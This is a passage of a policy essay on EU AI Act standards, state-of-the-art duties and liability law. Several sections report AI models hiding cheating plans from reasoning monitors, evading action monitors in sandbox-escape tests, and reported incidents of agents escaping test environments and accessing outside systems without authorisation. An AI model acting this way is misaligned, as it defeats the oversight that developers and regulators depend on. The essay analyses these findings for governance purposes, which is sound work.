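CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission replaced the request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. It also gave the standards bodies two months to send an updated work plan, so the plan and the finished standards were due at almost the same time. Probably no one expected to meet this deadline, and the standards bodies missed it. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies' presentation to national governments that September, gives the deadline as August 2026, a year later than the request does. By 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament, one standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

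Preparing a draft for public comment took about 70 per cent of the time between the request for EN 18286 and its citation. Experts first draft a standard in a working group. National standards bodies then collect public comments on the draft, a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote. Finally, the Commission cites the standard. For EN 18286, the draft was ready for public comment in October 2025, about 29 months after the request. Comments and approval took almost nine more months, until July 2026, and citation another three, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert. Even if the Commission had cited the standard on the day CEN and CENELEC adopted it, the process would have taken more than three years.

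The standards bodies told the governments that the work was delayed because the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The committee is large, with about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at its November 2025 meeting, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards on some subjects where no established practice exists, a problem that more staff would not solve. On those subjects, a committee has to invent a method, wait for researchers to find one, or leave the choice to each company.

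Late standards are common in EU law. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. The delay has frustrated the industry, but the way cement sets changes little in that time.

### The small drafting group

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work, who would finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also agreed that a standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing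 straight after publication.

The objection to the small group is that it takes the writing away from most of the people who joined the committee to do it. Suppose a consumer expert thinks a robustness test for a medical app should include elderly patients. In a working group, she can propose the wording while the text is being written. If she first sees a finished draft, she has to persuade a group working against a deadline to change it. The timing made the decision look worse. In July, Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about corporate dominance of the drafting, and the Ombudsman had opened her inquiry less than three weeks before the boards met.

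CEN-CENELEC replied that the group would only consolidate drafts, that the working groups would see each one, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. It also called the measure exceptional and temporary. This is a reasonable defence of the small group alone, but it is much weaker once the formal vote can also be skipped, because a comment made in the enquiry may then come too late to change the version the Commission cites. Companies could gain a presumption of conformity from a text that its drafters were already correcting.

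The European Ombudsman's decision (2026) doesn't settle whether the small group was fair to the other experts, because she can investigate only EU institutions such as the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

### How the delay moved the law

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the standards were not ready, legislators postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, but the Official Journal, which is authoritative, records the Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally due to apply.

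High-risk systems in the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Those that are safety components of regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. In the regulation's opening recitals, the European Union blames the delay on the late arrival of standards meant to help companies comply, and on the slow appointment of national authorities.

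The postponement also lets more products avoid the rules, because the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling copies to private employers without complying until it significantly changes the design, whereas a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply from the first sale. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

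Law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the EU's changes more cosmetic than real and says they have only given Brussels more time. The extra time will be useful only if the committee finishes the standards, and it may not. The request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write its own common specifications, though it said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps.

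None of this postponed the duties for frontier models, for which the Commission hasn't requested a standard. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in June 2030.

### How much models change in 41 months

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a rough measure of how much models change over such a period. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take those people before the model's success rate falls to 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its method and put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

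A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over *L* months. The table applies this formula to the timetables of several kinds of document.

| Timetable | Months | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, between revisions | 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Code of Practice, start to finished text | 12 | 3.3 | 8 |
| ISO standard, shortest | 18 | 6 | 23 |
| ISO standard, longest | 36 | 35 | 512 |
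| EN 18286, request to citation | 41 | 58 | 1,218 |

Suppose a committee starts writing a safety test based on tasks that take a person one hour, when the best models can complete half of them. If the length of task that models can complete half the time doubles every seven months, it will reach 35 hours after 36 months, which is most of a working week. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A model that can do three months of work unsupervised could do damage in ways that a one-hour test cannot reveal.

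METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals that a computer can score, so the time horizon may exaggerate what models can do in messier jobs. The horizon is also based on a success rate of 50 per cent, which is far too low for anything safety-critical. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, so the most recent estimates have wide margins of error. The horizon also doesn't measure alignment or danger, so a model with a longer horizon may be better or worse behaved than its predecessor.

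Forty-one months also overstates the age of the text, because a committee can keep updating a draft until it goes out for public comment. The draft of EN 18286 went out in October 2025, a year before citation, which gives a factor of between 3 and 8. However, the first high-risk rules apply only from December 2027. By then the draft will be about two years old and the factor will be between 11 and 64. Companies may use the standard for years after that. The age of the text matters little for EN 18286, which mostly governs how a company organises its work, but it would matter a great deal for a standard that prescribed how to test the model.

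### A model's written reasoning as evidence

A standard can also go out of date just because researchers' knowledge of how to check a model changes. Suppose that in mid-2025 a committee had drafted a standard that allowed a provider to show that its frontier model has no harmful intentions by monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

The committee would have had good grounds to rely on monitoring a model's reasoning. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning during programming tasks. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and a large group of researchers from competing companies, universities and government institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called such monitoring a new opportunity for safety and urged developers to preserve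 it.

They also called it fragile, and others had already shown why. Baker and colleagues found that a model penalised for writing down its plans to cheat could learn to cheat without writing them down. Researchers at Anthropic put hints into exam questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 per cent of the time. A careful committee would have known the evidence was imperfect but could still have accepted it as the best available.

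By December 2026 the evidence had become weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, so monitoring actions, the obvious substitute for reading the reasoning, is also becoming less reliable.

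*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), an OpenAI study published the month before, helps explain the change. It found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers improve pretraining to make models more capable, and they have no plans to stop. A company could therefore follow the committee's clause, never punish a model for what it writes, and still find that its models' written reasoning revealed less with each release.

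Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out how it reaches its answers, which could give the committee an alternative to relying on written reasoning. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them, but the team still doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. ISO's shortest timetable is also 18 months, so the team expects to have moved beyond today's methods by the time even a fast committee finishes a standard for them.

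A standard that banned written reasoning as evidence would also be a mistake, since the UK institute says other methods can't yet fully replace it. But the clause is written as if the value of this evidence were fixed. Suppose evaluators secretly instruct a model to sabotage 100 programming tasks. A monitor that sees only the model's actions catches 40 of them, and one that also reads its reasoning catches 80. A year later they repeat the test with the next model, and the monitors catch 40 and 45. The provider has complied with the clause both times, but reading the reasoning now adds 5 detections instead of 40. If the clause had required the provider to run this comparison for every model and report the difference, an official would have seen that the reasoning had become less useful for catching sabotage.

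### What the delay buys

The same example shows why a faster committee isn't always better. If the committee had finished in a year, as the drafters of the Code did, the Commission could have cited the clause in mid-2026. Providers would now be presumed to comply on the basis of evidence that researchers trust less and less, and the Commission would have to prove them wrong or withdraw the standard. On a 36-month timetable, the committee would be only halfway through and could still rewrite the clause.

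Delay can also give drafters time to fix a weak text that would otherwise be rejected. The Commission says its observers in JTC 21 catch faults early that would otherwise have led it to refuse citation, and that it often refused citation when it relied on outside consultants. If CEN and CENELEC had met the April 2025 deadline with the drafts that officials had criticised in February, the Commission would have had to reject them or give legal force to texts it thought inadequate.

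These benefits depend on what the committee does with the time. An extra year would be worth the wait if laboratories used it to try out a test on several models and compare their results. Much of the delay for the AI Act seems to have come from waiting for a final legal text, training newcomers and negotiating wording. That may have improved agreement among the experts, but it gives no reason to think the tests work better.

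Delays in writing standards also cost companies money. Smith gives the example of EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive assessments by notified bodies until the standards were ready in 2025. The AI Act is less demanding, since among the uses it lists, a missing standard generally forces only the makers of biometric systems to pay for such an assessment.

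### Which requirements last

The harm from a delay depends on what the standard requires. Nobody has measured how long different requirements stay useful, so the lifetimes in the table are rough judgements.

| Requirement | What makes it out of date | Likely life |
|---|---|---|
| Report sample sizes and margins of error | Very little, as the statistics are the same for every model | Decades |
| Keep incident records and name who is responsible | New kinds of incident | Many years |
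| Log what the system does | Systems that act in new ways | Several years |
| Protect the model against theft | New methods of attack | Years for principles, months for particular defences |
| Stay below a set limit for a dangerous ability | Better tools in users' hands | A year or two |
| Pass a named benchmark or set of attacks | Training on the test, stronger attackers | Months |
| Rely on a feature of current models, such as written reasoning | A change in how developers train models | Possibly until the next model |

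Even requirements that go out of date more slowly need some maintenance. A logging rule written for chatbots in 2023 might have required a record of each question and answer. An investigator studying an agent that works on a company's computers would also need a record of the commands it ran and the files it changed. The committee could add a line for these without reopening the rest of the rule. If models write down less of their reasoning, though, the log will still show what an agent did but less of why it did it.

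An official learns most about the model from the requirements that go out of date fastest, while those that last longest mostly inform her about the company. A few requirements avoid this trade-off because they specify a comparison but not its result. In the sabotage exercise, for example, the tasks and monitors can change with every release, but the difference between the two detection rates stays meaningful. Requirements to report margins of error, or to compare a forecast with what happened after release, work the same way.

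Standards bodies could also publish the durable parts first and keep working on the rest, but this has only partly happened. Quality management came first, but the standard for logging, which should be among the easiest subjects on the Commission's list, was still a draft in July 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). One obstacle may be the Commission's request for standards that are "not isolated from each other" and form one system. This is sensible for companies that will have to apply all of them together, but it gives the committee a reason to hold back a simple standard until it is consistent with the difficult ones.

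## Whether a duty to follow the state of the art keeps rules current

A rule stays current more easily if it doesn't name a method. Legislators can require a company to test its model according to the state of the art and leave the wording unchanged for decades, because the duty changes whenever researchers find a better test. If a 1990 law had required cars to have state-of-the-art brakes, carmakers would have to do far more today to comply with the same wording.

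"State of the art" means different things in different laws. A company may have to adopt a new method as soon as scientists publish it, once some engineers have made it work, or only after most of the industry has accepted it.

### The Kalkar decision

German law has a separate name for each of these levels, and the Federal Constitutional Court compared them in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). Under the Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The owner of a farm within a mile of the planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar sued to have its licence revoked, and an appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act.

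The least demanding level is the "generally accepted rules of technology". An official only has to find out what most practising technicians think, but the majority tends to lag behind new developments. The "state of technology", often translated as "state of the art", doesn't require general recognition or long use, so officials and judges have to take sides when experts disagree. The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding level, the "state of science and technology", which follows the latest scientific knowledge. In the full German judgment, the Court therefore concluded that the authority must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers can't yet provide it.

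The Court thought fixed safety figures would have been worse for the people living nearby. In the Court's view, rigid rules, if they could be written at all, would hold back both technical progress and the protection of citizens' rights, and would be a "regression at the expense of safety". Open wording offers what the Court called dynamic protection, because officials can adjust the precautions as knowledge grows, and can do so better than parliament. In return, operators have to accept some legal uncertainty. The Court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still where the harm would be worse, but it did not demand zero risk.

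This is a good argument for a moving reference, but it assumes that a public authority examines each plant before the operator may run it. The Federal Constitutional Court also later limited the argument in its 2021 climate decision. The court accepted that fixed rules can harm rights in fast-changing fields, but refused to treat that as a reason for parliament not to legislate.

### What standards bodies, the AI Act and the Code mean by it

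ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary that standards bodies share, defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A result from one laboratory does not meet this definition because it is not consolidated. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, repeats the definition and explains that it means generally accepted good practice, sometimes called the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and not necessarily the most advanced solution.

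The AI Act uses the same phrase in Article 8, which applies to high-risk systems. The Act doesn't define it, but the match suggests that legislators had accepted good practice in mind and not the newest research. Article 55, on general-purpose models with systemic risk, leaves out "generally acknowledged". The standardised protocols it requires must also reflect the state of the art, which is awkward for a new method, because nobody has had time to standardise it. (EU product liability law has yet another measure, the state of scientific and technical knowledge, which producers can invoke in their defence.)

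The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a higher bar for models with systemic risk. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of such models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. So what a maker of medical devices calls the state of the art is roughly what the Code calls best practice. Oddly, under the Code's definition, once every provider has adopted the best method, it becomes best practice and is no longer the state of the art.

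### Applying the definitions to one new method

Suppose university researchers publish a new way to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They find the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it, and run the safety tests again. On two large models, misbehaviour rises from 1 per cent of tests to 6 per cent. A second laboratory gets similar results on a third model, and one developer adopts the method, but the others don't. Three months later, another company is ready to release a model. Whether it has to use the method depends on the definition of "state of the art".

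| Measure | What it refers to | Must the company use the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology (German law) | What most practitioners accept | No |
| State of technology (German law) | What works in practice, even if few people use it | Probably, if officials find the results convincing |
| State of science and technology (German law) | The latest scientific knowledge | Yes, if scientists consider the check necessary |
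| State of the art (ISO/IEC Guide 2) | Consolidated findings and experience | Not yet |
| Generally acknowledged state of the art (AI Act, high-risk systems) | Probably accepted good practice | Not yet |
| Best practice (Code of Practice) | What providers accept as best | Not yet |
| State of the art (Code of Practice) | The forefront, beyond best practice | Probably |

If the company also sells a hiring tool built on the model, it would probably have to use the new check for the model but not for the tool. If every developer has adopted the check two years later, the check would meet all the definitions except perhaps the Code's definition of state of the art, which may by then require something newer.

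### What signatories of the Code must do

The glossary matters because the chapter requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Elsewhere it often requires only "appropriate" measures, which can include best practice. But signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be state-of-the-art too, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

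Each signatory writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that its staff are following it. Such reasons include a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even another company's, and a safeguard that is becoming less effective. The review must consider how the company develops and uses its models now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months.

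Before release, the company does a full risk assessment. Its evaluations must be accurate within the test setting (internal validity), indicate how the model behaves outside it (external validity) and give consistent results when others repeat them. Testers must match the skill of likely misusers in drawing out the model's abilities, and give it the tools its users are expected to have. They must also do open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for this work for most risks and methods.

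Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. If the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint anyone qualified, it may go ahead without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where available.

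The company explains its decision in a model report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time of release. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification, much like the defeaters in a safety case. The company must update the report if something materially undermines the justification. One of the Code's examples is a material improvement in evaluation methods. In our example, the researchers' paper could oblige companies to update the reports on models they were already selling. For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

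These update duties do more to keep the Code current than the definition does, because they specify when a company must reassess. But the Code has no common limit for acceptable risk, so each signatory sets and justifies its own risk levels. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission noticed the lack of formal performance indicators and found the reporting duties adequate for now.

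Even if a company follows every measure in the Code, its adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the Code's opening objectives. The Code's only presumption is that a company fulfils the measure on responsibilities if it assigns responsibility for risk to certain committees and senior managers, as appropriate for its risks. That presumption concerns how the company is organised and does not extend to how its model behaves.

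### A fixed reference model inside the Code

The chapter lets a signatory skip external evaluation and the six-monthly report updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment and whose risks the signatory found acceptable. It can also be a model that went on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

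To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The benchmarks can be simple but must be at least state-of-the-art. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

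The exemption is reasonable in principle, because qualified evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on the most capable models. But a model released before July 2025 never had to pass the Code's assessment, and it may be considered safe mostly because nobody has found a serious problem. Outsiders can also make an old model riskier by building better tools for it, as in the earlier example of the hospital network, so two models can both become more dangerous while their benchmark scores stay the same.

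The Code has a partial remedy. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped. But someone first has to notice that the old model is no longer safe, and a company gains little by re-examining a model whose status lets it skip work.

Small differences can also add up. A model that completes the full risk assessment can itself become a reference, even if it was exempt from external evaluation. Suppose each of ten successive models uses the previous one as its reference and scores one point higher, and the company reasonably treats each increase as minor. The tenth model then scores ten points more than the original, although nobody has judged a ten-point difference to be minor.

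Such chains can grow long, as they have under American medical device law. Since 1976, manufacturers have been able to sell many devices after showing "substantial equivalence" to an earlier one, which may date from before the law. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain behind a metal hip implant that its maker had recalled in 2010. It included 95 devices and spanned more than five decades. The Code's test is stricter, because signatories must use current benchmarks and keep a safety margin for uncertainty. It would be stricter still if every reference model had to pass a new full assessment after a set number of years.

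### How the Code itself changes

According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can propose changes earlier if the technology or the risks change. It then invites signatories to sign the new text, but they can decline, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. A company that finds a new version too strict can use its own method instead, but the Commission would expect an explanation, such as a comparison with the Code's measures. The company might also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

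Guidance is quicker, because it needs no new signatures. Signatories to the Code have already agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act, so the Office can make an open term more precise without changing the text. It has started work on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on the subject.

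Both routes avoid a long standards process, but each has a weakness. Companies can refuse a revised Code, and the AI Office can use guidance to make a duty stricter without their agreement.

### What has happened since August 2026

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes how OpenAI matched its safety work to the Code.

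Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

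The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further about two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

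In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

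These questions show one advantage of a duty to follow the state of the art. Officials could ask about a decline in monitoring within months of learning about it, without waiting for a committee to add the subject to a standard. They have not yet shown that they can enforce the duty, which would require them to find a company's evaluations below the state of the art and defend that judgement in court.

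### Whether companies get fair warning

The Constitutional Court accepted vague wording in a licensing system, where a reactor operator would learn before starting the plant if the authority thought its precautions were too weak. The same vagueness is harder to justify for frontier models, because their providers don't need a licence and may learn how the Commission reads "state of the art" only after release, when they face a fine.

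The Code sets no minimum age for a method before companies have to adopt it. If the researchers published their method two weeks before a company's planned release, the company would have to postpone the launch to use it properly, because an evaluation takes 20 business days. The AI Office could fix this with guidance, for example by expecting companies to consider any method published at least three months before release, and newer methods if they reveal a severe danger.

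Companies have some protection, because the Act allows the Commission to fine them for these breaches only if they acted intentionally or negligently. The Code also has them record why they relied on a particular method. A company that had considered the new test and written down a good reason for not using it would be in a much better position than one that had never heard of it.

Companies get clearer notice of what they must do under EU pollution law. It requires factories to use the "best available techniques", and the Commission publishes documents that identify those techniques for each industry after consulting governments, companies and environmental groups. Authorities then have four years to review existing permits. But the Commission aims to update each document only every eight years. An official list of methods for evaluating AI models would need revising far more often, and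 companies would be tempted to treat it as complete.

California gives companies even more certainty by letting them write much of the rule themselves. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. But SB 53 does not make any particular standard binding. The new method would not count as an industry-consensus practice until the industry agreed on it, so a developer could leave it out.

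### Who knows where the forefront is

Developers keep some of their strongest models and safety methods to themselves, so outsiders can't fully know what the state of the art is. Even the EU had to wait months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). If one developer has a much better test and keeps it secret, its competitors can't fairly be expected to use it. Publishing the test would raise the required standard for every developer, including the one that invented it, which may discourage companies from sharing.

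The AI Office receives reports from competing companies, so it may see that one of them uses a better test than the others. It must protect commercial secrets, so it can't simply tell the others how the test works. It could still put the general idea into guidance, or ask the others why they haven't found a way to measure the same risk.

The reports are also difficult to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and formats when they evaluate biological risks. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations call on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

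Some disagreements about testing are over which mistake a company should prefer to make, and no advance in testing can settle them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, takes an example from OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities in GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task but chose not to. If a model completes 50 of 100 such tasks, fails 20 and refuses 30, it scores 80 per cent by OpenAI's rule and 50 per cent if refusals count as failures. The higher figure is more cautious because it risks overstating the model's dangerous abilities rather than understating them.

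Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices, and companies to explain what they decided at each. This seems a useful addition to the Code. Companies would find it harder to present a value judgement as a technical result, though their explanations wouldn't show the AI Office which choice was right.

### When the best method isn't good enough

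A duty to use the best available method can still leave a company with poor evidence. If the best test for hidden aims catches only half of the models that have them, a company that uses it has met the duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations but still knows little about whether its model is safe.

The method can also become less effective over time. Monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less reliable as models have changed, whereas Kalkar rests on the assumption that safety knowledge will improve and that the law should keep up with it. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. The company said it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor reasoning. Its monitoring could be the best available and still be weaker than the monitoring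 it had used on an earlier model.

The Code deals with this through a separate rule. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. Otherwise it must hold back the model, restrict it or reduce the risk. This resembles the strictest German standard, under which an operator can't excuse a missing precaution by showing that nobody knows how to provide it.

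In Germany, however, the authority made that decision before the reactor could run. Under the Code, the company makes it, using criteria it chose itself. The AI Office can challenge the decision, but it may not receive the full report until the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the company to be acting in good faith. The duty to follow the state of the art can keep a company's tests current, but if those tests are too weak to show that a model is safe, the public still depends on the company's willingness to hold the model back.

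## How courts treat companies that followed a standard later found inadequate

A company that releases a model on weak evidence may later have to defend that decision in court. Suppose an AI agent passes every test in a recognised standard, then deletes a customer's records, and the customer sues. The developer argues that it met the standard, and the customer replies that researchers had already shown the tests to be out of date. No court has yet decided such a claim about a frontier model under a harmonised standard, but judges have heard the same argument in cases about factory noise, asbestos and artificial hips.

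Following a standard is evidence in both negligence and strict product liability claims, but it rarely decides the outcome. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a strict product liability claim, the court asks whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was.

### An official noise limit that did not protect everyone

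The closest case is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). In 1972 the British government published a code of practice on noise at work, which an expert committee had based on new research. It set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day and included a warning that the limit might not remove every risk, because some people are more sensitive than others. Mrs Baker had started work in a knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years the noise around her was about 85 decibels, which carries just under a third of the sound energy of 90. She lost a little hearing, and the trial judge valued the injury at £5,000 if her employer was liable.

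Employers could have found out how harmful noise below 90 decibels was. An ISO standard of 1975 and a British standard of 1976 let readers estimate what share of workers would lose hearing at each noise level. Neither set a limit, and the British standard referred readers to the 1972 noise code for one. An employer that met the official limit could therefore have estimated how many of its workers would still lose hearing.

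The UK Supreme Court ruled against Mrs Baker by three votes to two, holding that an average employer could rely on the noise code until the late 1980s. In 1986 a European directive required employers to offer ear protectors above 85 decibels, and a British consultation made this generally known in 1987 and 1988. The trial judge had allowed employers two years to organise protection, so their liability began on 1 January 1990, the day the new regulations took effect.

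The majority thought it unfair to expect an ordinary employer to overrule a clear official limit. Safety consultants and government inspectors used the same 90-decibel limit. In 1975 an inspector measured 89 decibels at one of the companies and recommended no action. The Court of Appeal had interpreted the employer's separate duty under the Factories Act more strictly, reasoning that a place is either safe or unsafe whatever people believe at the time. The majority rejected this and judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the day.

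Lord Dyson, one of the majority, added that following an official code does not always protect an employer. It may not if lobbying has weakened the code, if everyone in the field has become resigned to the danger, or if the code has fallen behind science and technology. An employer also loses the protection once it knows, or ought to know, that the code is out of date.

### Employers who knew more

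Two larger employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had to act five years earlier than the rest. Courtaulds had opposed a European proposal for an 85-decibel limit because of the cost, without claiming that such noise was harmless. At Pretty Polly, a memorandum of December 1982 included a table showing that 40 years at 85 decibels would damage the hearing of 10 per cent of workers. The trial judge found that both companies understood the danger by the beginning of 1983. He again allowed two years, so they had to protect their staff from 1985. (Neither had to pay in these test cases, because none of the employees who sued them proved that the work had damaged their hearing.)

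Lord Mance disagreed with the other two majority judges about this. He objected to making the companies worse off for thinking harder about the risk when they had no facts that other employers lacked, since Pretty Polly's table came from the ISO standard. The objection is serious because a company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to investigate. But Lord Mance accepted that an employer has a greater duty if its extra resources produce new knowledge. A frontier developer's private test results are new knowledge, so even on his view the developer could not rely on a public standard alone.

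The two dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, would have held even average employers liable from the late 1970s. The noise code included a warning that some workers remained at risk, employers could use the 1976 standard to estimate how many, and ear protectors were affordable. Lord Kerr was particularly critical of a consultant who testified that he had advised companies on how to comply with the code, but not on how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers. Whenever a standard becomes the accepted measure of safety, a compliance team may similarly work through every clause without asking whether the product is dangerous.

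Lord Clarke also pointed out that the science of noise had hardly changed since 1970. Industry and regulators had changed how much risk they would accept. *Baker* is therefore less reassuring for AI companies than it first looks, because an AI standard is more likely to fail because models or tests have changed, which is one of the situations in which Lord Dyson thought a code might give no protection. Two years was also a reasonable time for factories that had to measure noise, buy equipment and train staff, but a developer that can restrict a model within a day could hardly justify taking as long.

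### Dangers that competent people did not know about

A company is in a stronger position if nobody in its field could be expected to know of the danger. In October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both lost the use of their legs. The staff had kept glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in disinfectant so that germs on the glass would not reach the needle, and some of the disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) came before the England and Wales Court of Appeal, where Lord Justice Denning warned that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". The judges found no negligence, because the risk first came to the British medical profession's attention in a book published in 1951.

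The anaesthetist's precaution against infection created a danger that nobody knew about at the time, and AI developers' precautions can do the same. In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported that punishing a model for writing down plans to cheat can teach it to hide those plans. A developer that punished its models this way before then could rely on *Roe*, but one that started later would have much more difficulty.

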